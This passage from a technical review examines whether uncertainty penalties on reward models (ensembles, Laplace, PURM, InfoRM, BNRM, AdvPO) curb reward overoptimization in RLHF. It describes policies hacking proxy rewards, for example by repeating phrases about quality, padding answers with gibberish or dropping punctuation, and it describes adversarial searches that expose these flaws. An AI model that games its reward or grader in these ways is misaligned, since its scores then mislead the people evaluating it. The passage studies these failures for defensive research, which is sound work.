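The weakness of a linear head is feature collapse, in which the network maps an unfamiliar response so close to familiar ones that it gets a similar σ. For example, an answer might keep the tone and layout of a good one but get a crucial fact wrong. If the features represent only tone and layout, the linear head gives both answers the same σ. An encoder has the same problem, and its σ output may also be wrong when the features do differ.

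### Last-layer uncertainty during policy training

The most direct measurements for language models come from Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. Their uncertainty estimate is

U = b · √(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the reward model's last-layer representation of the prompt and response. The matrix M is λI plus the sum of eeᵀ over both responses in every training comparison. They prove that, with high probability, the reward error is at most U plus a constant, assuming an infinitely wide network and a further technical condition. The factor b depends on the confidence required, but they tune it in practice.

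M adds up the responses separately, whereas the matrix in Zhu and colleagues' method adds up the differences between them. So U measures how familiar a response is, which isn't always how much the comparisons reveal about its reward. Zhu and colleagues' four-action example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of a₁ with a₂ and one of a₂ with a₃. Leaving out b and λ, the two matrices give these uncertainties relative to a₃:

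| Action | True reward | Using differences | Using separate responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a₁ | −0.9 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| a₂ | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| a₄ | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

With separate responses, the good action a₄ has the largest uncertainty because it never appears in the data, while the bad actions look certain only because they appear often.

U could still work well in RLHF if the harmful responses are mostly unfamiliar ones. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used gold reward models with 13 billion parameters, and proxies and policies with 7 billion. Their two datasets were conversations with an assistant (Anthropic HH) and summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The gold model labelled the comparisons, and the researchers then randomly mislabelled 30% of the pairs. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for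 1,500 steps with no KL penalty so that overoptimization would be severe. Every ten steps, they recorded the proxy reward, the gold reward and the uncertainty of the generated responses.

On both datasets, U generally rose as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, about as large in total as the 7-billion-parameter proxy, tracked the gap less well. On the summaries, the disagreement among its models didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models instead of three didn't help. A Gaussian process built on 2,000 training examples did about as well as U on the conversations. On the summaries, its uncertainty grew markedly between steps 100 and 500, even though the two rewards were still close.

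These results are published as curves and scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. They cover the whole of training, during which both the gap and U increase, so anything else that rises steadily, such as the step number, would also correlate with the gap. A correlation over the course of training is enough for deciding when to stop, but a penalty on individual responses must, at each step, be larger for the responses that the proxy overestimates most.

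A more recent experiment suggests that reward models can disagree more about responses that are closer to their training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) optimized 14-billion-parameter policies against the mean of three small reward models, using accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as the gold standard. The three starting policies differed in how strongly earlier training had held them to a reference. The most tightly held policy produced the responses closest to the reward models' training data in feature space, yet the reward models disagreed most about them, with an average standard deviation of 2.09, compared with 1.80 for the least tightly held policy.

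The evidence is weak. Sahoo and colleagues describe the three correlations between disagreement and the proxy-gold gap only as moderate, higher and highest, and three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. Their measure of the gap is also unstable. It reached −3 million in one run, probably because it divides by a starting value near zero.

### AdvPO's policies

Zhang and colleagues also built a training method on U, called adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO). An imaginary adversary picks the final-layer weights that are worst for the policy, within an ellipsoid around the estimated weights. The policy's score is its average reward minus the average reward of a set of reference responses, such as the annotators' preferred ones. Solving the adversary's problem gives

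average estimated advantage over the references − b · √(gᵀM⁻¹g)

where g is the average feature vector of the policy's responses minus that of the references. The usual KL penalty is applied as well.

This penalty is never larger than the average of separate penalties on each response. Suppose one response has a unit more of some uncertain feature than its reference, and another has a unit less. Separate penalties would lower both scores, but in AdvPO the two differences cancel. If the reward is linear in the features, the cancellation is correct for the average reward, because the errors in the two predicted rewards cancel too.

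Ordinary PPO overoptimized on both datasets, as measured by the gold model, while AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the starting policy. U also stayed stable under AdvPO, but AdvPO trains for this, so it isn't separate evidence that U is accurate.

Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 conversation prompts and 100 posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses for the first method in each row.

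| Comparison | Conversations: win, loss | Summaries: win, loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate penalties using U, against PPO | 33.5, 27.0 | 50, 30 |
| Separate penalties using U, against an ensemble penalty | 39.5, 31.0 | 64, 26 |
| AdvPO, against PPO | 31.0, 20.0 | 75, 18 |
| AdvPO, against PPO with references | 35.5, 25.0 | 55, 39 |
| AdvPO, against separate penalties using U | 36.0, 24.5 | 67, 30 |
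| AdvPO, against AdvPO without references | 36.5, 30.5 | 74, 17 |

On the summaries, much of AdvPO's lead over PPO seems to come from the reference responses, since the lead falls from 57 points to 16 when PPO uses the same references. That 16-point lead and the corresponding 10.5-point lead on the conversations are each a little under two standard errors. Separate penalties using U beat PPO by about 2.3 standard errors on the summaries and 1.2 on the conversations.

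The choice of checkpoints also favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is a poor rule when the policy is exploiting the proxy. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty not keep rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage could therefore come from using U to decide when to stop. PPO with the same stopping rule would have been a useful control.

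### Searching for disagreement

An adversarial search can find failures that ordinary training rarely reaches. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a policy to produce responses that one reward model scores above average and a second scores very low. For tests with a known standard, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and two 8-billion-parameter proxies trained with different random seeds.

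The correlation between the proxies' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from the adversarial policy. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative when it is high but mostly adds noise when it is low, so a penalty that applies at every level isn't ideal. A penalty that starts only above some threshold would fit their data better.

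The low correlation on ordinary responses isn't necessarily a defect. Pessimism needs uncertainty to track overestimation, and even an exact posterior can be equally uncertain about good and bad responses. The −0.70 is also hard to interpret, because Bukharin and colleagues use one symbol both for the models' disagreement and for R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the two models' scores and λ is between 8 and 12 in the attacks. If they plotted R₁ − λR₂, the correlation mostly shows that the second model gives bad responses low scores.

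The attacks also succeeded against much larger reward models. Human judges rated the adversarial response worse than the alternative in 100% of pairs for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and the 340-billion model to responses that lacked punctuation. Attacks on one model mostly failed on the others, which is encouraging for ensembles, but the search had selected responses on which two models disagreed.

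Training a policy on μ − kσ favors responses with high scores and low disagreement, whereas Bukharin and colleagues searched for responses with high disagreement. An uncertainty penalty would lower the scores of the responses they found. They acknowledge that their method can miss a bad response that every model scores highly.

Their remedy adds about 1,000 adversarial responses to the training data as rejected examples, retrains the reward model and repeats the process once. Policies could then train for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared, but the method required three times as much compute. The best gold reward improved only slightly. The method uses disagreement to find errors and correct the mean, so σ doesn't have to be accurate during policy training.

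### Small changes to the input

In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) tested whether an optimizer can make an amortized posterior confidently wrong. They studied neural posterior estimation, one of the simulation-based methods whose coverage Hermans and colleagues measured. For each observation x, they searched for the small change δ that most altered the estimated posterior, measured by KL(q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ)).

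On six benchmark problems, with 10,000 held-out observations each, these changes to the data altered the posterior by several orders of magnitude more than random changes of the same size. As the changes grew, the posteriors became overconfident around wrong parameter values and their coverage fell. On some problems, comparison with MCMC confirmed that the network's posterior for the altered data was wrong. Successful changes differed greatly between networks, which suggests that they depended on flaws specific to each network.

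The proposed defense adds a training penalty that makes the output less sensitive to the input. For a small input change δ, the KL divergence is approximately ½δᵀFδ, where F is the Fisher information matrix of q with respect to the input. The penalty is proportional to the trace of F. It made the networks much more robust with only a small loss of accuracy on unaltered data, but training took about four times as long and the posteriors tended to be too wide. Ensembles and added noise barely helped.

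For a reward encoder that outputs a normal distribution, the trace works out as

(|∇μ|² + 2|∇σ|²) / σ²

where the gradients are with respect to the input features. The encoder can lower this penalty by changing μ and σ more gradually or by making σ larger. Both would remove sudden dips in σ near the training responses, which a pessimistic policy could otherwise exploit. But the penalty also favors a nearly constant σ, which can't tell responses apart, and it applies only at training inputs. Small changes to a text can also matter, since adding "not" to a sentence may reverse its value.

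Gloeckler and colleagues leave amortized variational inference to future work. Their attacks also adjust numerical data using the network's gradients, while a policy has to find real text by trial and error. The results therefore show that amortized posteriors can have such flaws, but not how often policy training would find them.

Better inference doesn't reliably remove the problem. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian image classifiers trained with mean-field variational inference, dropout and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Simple attacks broke all of them, and their uncertainty failed to flag altered images even when the attack targeted only accuracy. By contrast, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports some robustness, though less for variational inference than for more accurate methods, and its theoretical guarantee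 covers only infinitely large networks. Feng and colleagues also reexamined several earlier claims of robustness, and the apparent benefits disappeared once they corrected implementation errors.

### Penalties and errors in learned simulators

Offline model-based reinforcement learning provides a cleaner test because the correlations are measured on behavior that real optimization produces. An algorithm learns a simulator from a fixed dataset, trains a policy inside it and lowers the reward where the simulator is uncertain. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) compared several uncertainty estimates on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

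They first measured how well each uncertainty estimate ranked the simulator's errors on data collected by other policies. Then they trained policies inside the simulator without a penalty and selected the five whose returns the simulator overestimated most. They replayed each step from those policies in the true environment to obtain the actual error. The table gives rank correlations between uncertainty and error.

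| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah: other data | HalfCheetah: exploiting policies | Hopper: other data | Hopper: exploiting policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Largest variance output by any member | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| KL divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

For the two better estimates, optimization weakened the correlation substantially on HalfCheetah and not at all on Hopper. The size of the drop therefore depends on the environment, and it can't be predicted from a good result on ordinary data. However, even a correlation of 0.61 is useful.

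The variance in the second row comes from a network output, like an encoder's σ, and it did nearly as well as the ensemble. But each simulator network trains on the next states that occurred, so its variance output is fitted to observed errors. A reward encoder trained on comparisons has no true rewards in its data from which to compute such errors.

The estimates also detected large simulator errors better than they detected distance from the data. For the top 10% of cases, the ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 for error and 0.79 for distance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Lu and colleagues connect the weaker result to feature collapse. They also see a benefit, because a penalty that follows error lets a policy explore unfamiliar states where the simulator is still accurate.

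These correlations could be lower for a policy trained with the penalty, because the policies tested were not trained to produce responses with low uncertainty. The same is true for the PPO runs in which Zhang and colleagues compared U with the reward gap.

### The missing test of an amortized reward model

No published study appears to measure whether the σ of an amortized variational reward model tracks its reward error while a policy optimizes against the model. Miao and colleagues come closest with InfoRM, a reward model whose encoder outputs a distribution over a compressed representation of the response. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that responses GPT-4 identified as reward hacking lay far from the starting model's responses in this representation.

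They measure the separation by the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each deviation by the usual spread in that direction. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, the squared distance has a known distribution, and they flag a response when the probability of a distance at least that large is below a threshold such as 1%. The share of flagged responses tracks the severity of reward hacking during training. The earlier version, *InfoRM* (2024), reports that the link between outliers and overoptimized responses is weak in reward models without the compressed representation.

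This is good evidence that a variational reward model's features can reveal hacking. But the distance compares a response with the starting model's usual output and doesn't use the variance that the encoder predicts for that response, so the detector could work even if that variance were badly wrong.

A direct test could use the same gold-model setup as Zhang and colleagues, whose reward modelling took about one day and PPO about two on clusters of eight-GPU machines. It would train one policy on μ and another on μ − kσ, and record the following at regular intervals:

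1. The values of μ, σ and the gold reward for several responses to each prompt, with the proxy and gold rewards on a common scale and measured relative to a reference response.
2. The rank correlation between σ and the overestimate μ − gold, computed separately for each prompt and training step so that a shared upward trend can't produce it.
3. The share of responses whose gold reward falls below μ − kσ, compared with the same share before optimization.
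4. The average σ and average overestimate of each policy. If σ falls under the second policy while the overestimate grows, the policy is exploiting errors in σ.

Computing a last-layer uncertainty from the same network would show whether the σ output or the features caused a failure. The features are the likely cause if both estimates fail to flag the same responses as uncertain, but if only σ fails to flag them, the cause is the encoder's extrapolation.

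## Policy experiments that penalize uncertain rewards

Several groups have lowered uncertain rewards during best-of-n sampling or policy training, and most report less overoptimization. These results can make the uncertainty estimates look better than they are, because a new reward model often predicts the mean reward more accurately too, and almost any penalty that slows optimization will delay the fall in gold reward.

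### Averaging and penalizing an ensemble

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. They repeated Gao and colleagues' setup with open models, using a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model of 7 billion, and proxy reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data, and the proxies differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the output layer. In some runs they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators.

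They tried three ways of combining the five scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a coefficient λ times the variance. The mean does not penalize uncertainty. The lowest of five independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations below their mean, so taking the lowest score is similar to using μ − 1.16σ, with no coefficient to tune.

In best-of-n with the 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, all three rules improved the final gold score over the average single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Averaging therefore accounts for much of the gain. The penalties made a difference with noisy labels, where the gold score eventually fell when using the mean but not when using the other two rules.

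In PPO, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), which barely lowered the gold score. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the gold score considerably. With noisy labels, the ensemble's variance grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on the mean reward and only about 20% when it trained on the variance-penalized reward.

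Most reasonable values of λ worked well, so the exact size of the penalty mattered little here. This is encouraging for methods whose σ has the wrong overall scale.

Later results suggest that the advantage of a penalty over plain averaging depends on the model. Miao and colleagues compared all three ensemble rules with InfoRM, their reward model with a compressed representation, and had GPT-4 judge the resulting policies. The table gives the percentage of helpfulness prompts on which InfoRM's policy won minus the percentage on which it lost, so a lower number means a stronger ensemble.

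| Ensemble rule | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 33.9 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 12.8 |
| Lowest score | 26.3 | 14.5 | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| Variance penalty | 33.1 | 17.1 | 30.1 | 25.3 |

Taking the lowest score worked best on the two Llama models. On Mistral and Qwen, the plain mean was clearly better than either pessimistic rule.

### Errors that every member shares

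Averaging and penalizing both work only if the ensemble members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on test data can give very different rewards once a policy optimizes against them. Ensembles reduced overoptimization, and they worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither version eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

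Disagreement among an ensemble's members does not reveal the errors they share. For example, suppose each of five members has an error with a variance of 1, and every pair of errors has the same correlation.

| Correlation between members' errors | Standard deviation of the mean's error | Disagreement between members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.22 |

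As the correlation rises, the mean becomes less accurate while the members appear to agree more. Developers could correct for this by increasing k if the correlation were the same for every response. But if all five members overrate long answers, their errors are most similar on the responses that exploit this flaw.

### Three explanations for a gain

A policy trained on μ − kσ could get a higher gold reward than one trained with an ordinary reward model for three reasons. First, μ may be better than the ordinary model's score. Second, the penalty may act as a generic regularizer, which limits optimization without distinguishing good responses from bad. Third, σ may be larger where μ overestimates the reward, which is the only one of these explanations that supports pessimism.

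Training with the same μ and k = 0 tests the first explanation. To separate the other two, researchers could make the penalty uninformative by giving every response the same σ or shuffling the σ values among responses to the same prompt. They could also compare the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting policy, since a policy that has moved less has usually overoptimized less.

A constant σ should make no difference in the simplest setting, because it lowers every reward equally. Any effect must come from a detail of training, such as a limit on the size of rewards.

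A shuffled σ is a stronger control because it keeps the spread of the penalties. In best-of-n, it adds noise to the ranking. For example, if proxy scores and shuffled penalties were both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-12,500 would select a response whose proxy score is about 2.8 standard deviations above average, instead of 3.9. Best-of-200 without a penalty would reach about the same proxy score. If the gold score peaks well before n = 12,500, this random penalty can therefore improve the gold score of the selected response.

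Such an improvement can be large. If a = 1 and b = 0.25 in Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d), the gold score peaks at 1.0 when n is about 150 and falls to 0.80 by n = 12,500. Simply stopping at the peak would therefore beat the final score by 25%. A penalized method's result is more convincing if it exceeds the highest gold score that the unpenalized method reaches at any n.

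In reinforcement learning, a shuffled penalty has the same expected value for each response to a prompt, so it doesn't change which policy is best. But it makes the updates noisier and can slow learning. An experiment that reports only the number of steps before reward hacking begins can't rule out that slower learning delayed it.

### A Laplace penalty in best-of-n

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, changed the penalty without changing the mean. They used the same sizes of policy and gold model as Coste and colleagues, with a proxy of 70 million parameters. They trained the proxy with LoRA and afterwards applied a Laplace approximation to the LoRA weights. The variance of a response's reward is then

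Λ = gᵀVg

where V is the approximate covariance of the LoRA weights and g is the gradient of the reward with respect to those weights. The mean remains the score of the original proxy, so a better mean cannot explain any difference between the penalized and unpenalized results.

Yang and colleagues sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of either the standard deviation √Λ or the variance Λ reduced overoptimization considerably. The two penalties performed similarly, though the variance may have worked slightly better at smaller n.

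The comparison also holds the KL divergence fixed, because the divergence of best-of-n depends only on n if there are no ties. The remaining possibility is that the penalty acts like noise in the ranking, which shuffling Λ would test.

Yang and colleagues ran the cleanest of the policy experiments, but it doesn't test amortization, because the Laplace approximation puts the uncertainty in weights that all responses share. They tested the penalty only in best-of-n, but they also show how badly reinforcement learning can go without one. In their example, a policy ended up repeating phrases about quality and integrity, which the proxy scored at 7.1 and the gold model at −0.9.

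They also applied the Laplace approximation to every member of an ensemble. They assumed that the members' errors are independent, so they calculated the variance of the ensemble's mean by dividing the members' average variance by the number of members. If the errors of five members had a correlation of 0.8, the correct variance would be 4.2 times larger. Their formula also leaves out the disagreement between the members' mean scores, which is the signal that Coste and colleagues used.

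### PURM: a learned variance and an overlap penalty

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, tested a penalty based on a variance that a network outputs in one pass. Their model, PURM, gives each response a normal reward distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of a preference is the Bradley-Terry probability averaged over the two rewards:

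P(A preferred to B) = E[sigmoid(z)], where z has mean μ_A − μ_B and variance σ_A² + σ_B²

PURM maximizes this likelihood without a prior or a KL term. Its output resembles that of an amortized variational model, but PURM does not approximate a posterior. Its σ describes how random the reward itself is, which is aleatoric uncertainty. Repeating every comparison in the dataset 100 times would not change the σ that maximizes the likelihood.

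Sun and colleagues argue that training nevertheless gives σ sensible values, because a smaller σ raises the likelihood when the model ranks a pair correctly and a larger σ raises it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. For example, if the preferred response's mean is 1 point below the other's, the probability of the observed choice is 27% with no spread and about 35% when z has a standard deviation of 2.

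But the code printed in the paper implements a different loss. It averages log sigmoid(z) over draws of z, whereas the formula takes the log of the average sigmoid. Because log sigmoid is concave, spreading z around a fixed mean always lowers this average. In the same example, it falls from −1.31 to about −1.64. If the experiments used this code, a smaller σ reduced the loss on every pair, including the ones the model got wrong.

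#### What the penalty measures

PURM does not subtract σ directly. It subtracts λ·u, where u is the average overlap between a response's reward distribution and those of other responses. The overlap of two normal distributions is their Bhattacharyya coefficient:

√(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The measure equals 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. Sun and colleagues chose it because a given σ matters more when the compared rewards are close together. During policy training, they compare each response with up to 10,000 earlier ones.

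The difficulty is that u also falls when a response's mean moves away from the others. Suppose the earlier responses have means that are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and each has a σ of 0.1. With λ = 10, the value Sun and colleagues used, the formula gives:

| New response | μ | σ | Overlap u | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.67 |
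| Unusually high score | 6 | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Unusually high score, larger σ | 6 | 0.3 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

The response with an unusually high score gets a much smaller penalty than the ordinary one, even when the high-scoring response's σ is three times as large. A pessimistic penalty should be larger for unusually high scores, since they are the most likely to be overestimates.

This also makes PURM's uncertainty tests hard to interpret. In one test, Sun and colleagues reversed a growing share of the training labels, and u was highest when about half were reversed. Reversing half the labels makes them random, and training on random labels gives responses similar means, which raises the overlap whatever σ is. In another test, u was 48% to 110% higher on mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese texts than on ordinary chat. σ may have been larger on these texts, or the means may have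 been closer together.

#### What happened in training

The reward model had 8 billion parameters and the policy 3 billion. Sun and colleagues trained the proxy on half of their preference data and used a second reward model, trained on the other half, as the gold standard. This is a weaker standard than a much larger model would be, because a bias present throughout the data would affect both reward models.

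With PPO, the gold reward began to fall at around 1,500 steps for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, somewhat later for an ensemble, and at around 3,000 steps for PURM, which also reached the highest peak of any method. Without the uncertainty penalty (λ = 0), PURM was only slightly better than the Bradley-Terry model, so most of the gain came from the penalty rather than from a better mean. With λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

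The higher peak is evidence against the simplest form of the regularizer explanation, because a policy that followed the same path more slowly would reach the same peak later. It doesn't show that σ was informative, since u also depends on the means. Holding σ constant would be an especially useful control for PURM, because u would then vary between responses only when their means differ. Sun and colleagues do not report this control, a shuffled penalty, or a comparison at equal KL divergence.

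How u changed during training also fits the concern about the means. Between steps 200 and 300, u fell sharply while the reward rose quickly. Sun and colleagues suggest that the policy had discovered an effective way of responding. But u would fall then even if every σ stayed the same, because the method compares the new responses with earlier ones, and the new ones score higher.

### InfoRM: distance in an amortized latent space

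InfoRM's compressed representation has 128 or 256 numbers, and a second network turns it into a reward. A KL term pulls the encoder's distribution for each response towards a standard normal, which removes information that doesn't help predict preferences.

Because responses that exploit the reward model tend to be outliers in this space, Miao and colleagues (2025) penalize distance from the starting model's responses. The policy trains on

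r(x, y) − γ · √((h − m)ᵀC⁻¹(h − m))

where h is the representation of the response, m and C are the mean and covariance of the starting model's representations, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the same Mahalanobis distance that their detector uses, so the penalty also ignores the encoder's own standard deviations.

#### The link to pessimism

Miao and colleagues derive the penalty in three steps:

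1. Assume that the reward is linear in the representation, r = θ · h, and take the lowest reward over an ellipsoid of plausible θ, as Zhu and colleagues do. This is the estimated reward minus a multiple of √(hᵀS⁻¹h), where the matrix S sums the squared differences between preferred and rejected responses.
2. Assume that the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from the starting model, with representations that average zero. S is then about twice the matrix of the starting model's own representations.
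3. Measure h from the starting model's average, which gives the Mahalanobis distance up to a constant.

The reward in InfoRM is not linear in h, because the second network is nonlinear. The independence assumption is also doubtful, since both responses answer the same prompt and so have much in common. If a feature has a correlation of 0.96 between the two responses, their differences in that feature are small, and the derivation underestimates that feature's uncertainty by a factor of five. Zhu and colleagues' four-action example includes an extreme case, in which two actions share a feature.

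In the derivation, the penalty also depends on the amount of data. S grows with the number of comparisons, so 100 times as many would make the penalty ten times smaller. The implemented penalty instead uses the covariance of the starting model's responses, which does not depend on the number of comparisons. It measures how unusual a response is, and γ must be set to account for everything else, including the amount of data. The derivation also applies the worst case to each response separately, whereas AdvPO applies it to the policy's average reward.

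#### Results

Miao and colleagues had no gold reward, so they used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses. The table shows win rate minus loss rate, in percentage points, for policies based on Llama2-7B.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InfoRM against an ordinary reward model | 44.6 | 56.0 | 39.5 | 57.9 |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 4.0 | 22.9 | 1.0 | 23.2 |
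| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with a KL penalty | 44.0 | 5.8 | 22.0 | 4.2 |

On the helpfulness prompts and AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, nearly all the gain came from InfoRM's reward rather than the distance penalty. The penalty helped more on harmlessness and PKU-SafeRLHF, where InfoRM alone still showed some overoptimization. A KL penalty did almost as well there, but it limited the policy's gains on the other two sets. The distance penalty was therefore more selective than the KL penalty, as pessimism requires, although Miao and colleagues did not match the two policies for KL divergence.

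The comparison with an ordinary reward model also makes InfoRM look better because neither policy had a penalty. When only the policy trained with the ordinary reward model had a KL penalty, it won 37.8% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, and the InfoRM policy won 29.7%.

In another experiment, Miao and colleagues used the share of outliers only to decide when to stop training. With this rule, a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did better than one trained with a KL penalty. A warning signal can thus be useful even when it isn't subtracted from the reward.

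### BNRM: no variance in the reward

Neither best-of-n nor PPO with BNRM subtracts a variance, so any improvement that Duan and colleagues report must come from the reward score itself. The priors, the non-negative factors or other details of training could have changed that score.

The best-of-n test of BNRM used up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. On Gemma-2-2B, the responses selected by the ordinary Bradley-Terry proxy had the highest proxy scores but the lowest gold scores. BNRM's gold score remained in line with its proxy score. This is good evidence that BNRM has a better mean reward under moderate optimization. The largest n was far smaller than the 12,500 that Coste et al. and Yang et al. used.

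In the PPO experiment, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned two language models of 8 billion parameters and tested them on eight benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The averages printed for the untrained models do not match the individual scores. Recalculating them gives:

| Policy | Printed average | Average of the eight scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1, before PPO | 62.83 | 67.51 |
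| Llama-3.1, PPO with BNRM | 74.98 | 74.98 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3, before PPO | 55.68 | 62.08 |
| OpenRLHF-Llama3, PPO with BNRM | 62.25 | 62.25 |

The gain on Llama-3.1 is therefore 7.5 points instead of 12.2. Most of it comes from TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%, and RACE, where it rose from 66.5% to 83.3%. The average gain on the other six benchmarks was 0.6 points.

On OpenRLHF-Llama3, the gain shrinks from 6.6 points to 0.2. The printed averages for the five competing reward models are also too low. When recalculated, four of them are higher than BNRM's, with the best at 63.9. The fifth, InfoRM, averages 62.0.

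Duan and colleagues also compared the Llama-3.1 policy with its starting model on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy in 50% of cases and the starting model in 22%. Two human experts judged 50 of the pairs and, on average, preferred the trained policy in 51% and the starting model in 31%. The standard error of that 20-point lead is roughly 10 points. Both comparisons suggest that training improved the responses, but neither includes a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, so they don't show how much BNRM contributed.

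### Pessimism without a posterior

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic, without estimating σ. Its method, PET, fine-tunes the reward model to lower the scores of responses that an optimizer finds while keeping the model consistent with the preference data.

If no answer in the data is longer than 300 words, a reward that keeps rising with length and one that falls after 300 words could fit the comparisons equally well. If the optimizer then starts producing 1,000-word answers, PET favors the second. On a summarization task, a policy trained on PET's reward performed well without any KL penalty, even though it moved far from the starting policy.

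PET has an advantage over an amortized σ because its training includes the responses that optimization finds. But PET protects only against exploits that its search uncovers, and stronger optimization may find others. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training has the same limitation.

*From Curiosity to Caution* proposes a simpler penalty for best-of-n. The method trains a network to make predictions about typical responses and lowers the reward of a response when the prediction error is large. This reverses the sign of a bonus that reinforcement learning researchers have long used to encourage exploration of unfamiliar states. The penalty takes little compute and doesn't require a posterior. But it measures how unfamiliar a response is, so it can also penalize an unusual response even when the comparisons determine its reward well.

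These methods are a practical baseline for variational reward models. If σ is no better than prediction error or feature-space distance at identifying overestimated responses, the posterior adds little to pessimistic policy optimization.

### The missing control

Most of the experiments include a run with the same mean and no penalty, but none appears to include a run with a constant or shuffled σ.

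| Experiment | Same mean without the penalty | Constant or shuffled σ | Comparison at equal KL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coste and colleagues, ensembles | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, Laplace | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues, PURM | Yes | No | No |
| Miao and colleagues, distance penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Duan and colleagues, BNRM | No penalty used | No | In best-of-n only |

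The control would be easy to add. In best-of-n, researchers could shuffle the stored σ values among the responses to each prompt and select again, without generating new text. In reinforcement learning, it would take one more training run. Comparing the gold reward under the real and shuffled penalties, at equal KL divergence, would show how much the information in σ helps.

Even the basic experiment, training a language model with a penalty on the uncertainty of an amortized variational reward model, has not been done. Pan and colleagues' June 2026 work on an uncertainty-aware reward model does not provide that test. The gridworld test of AVRIL's risk-averse policies had no constant-σ control.
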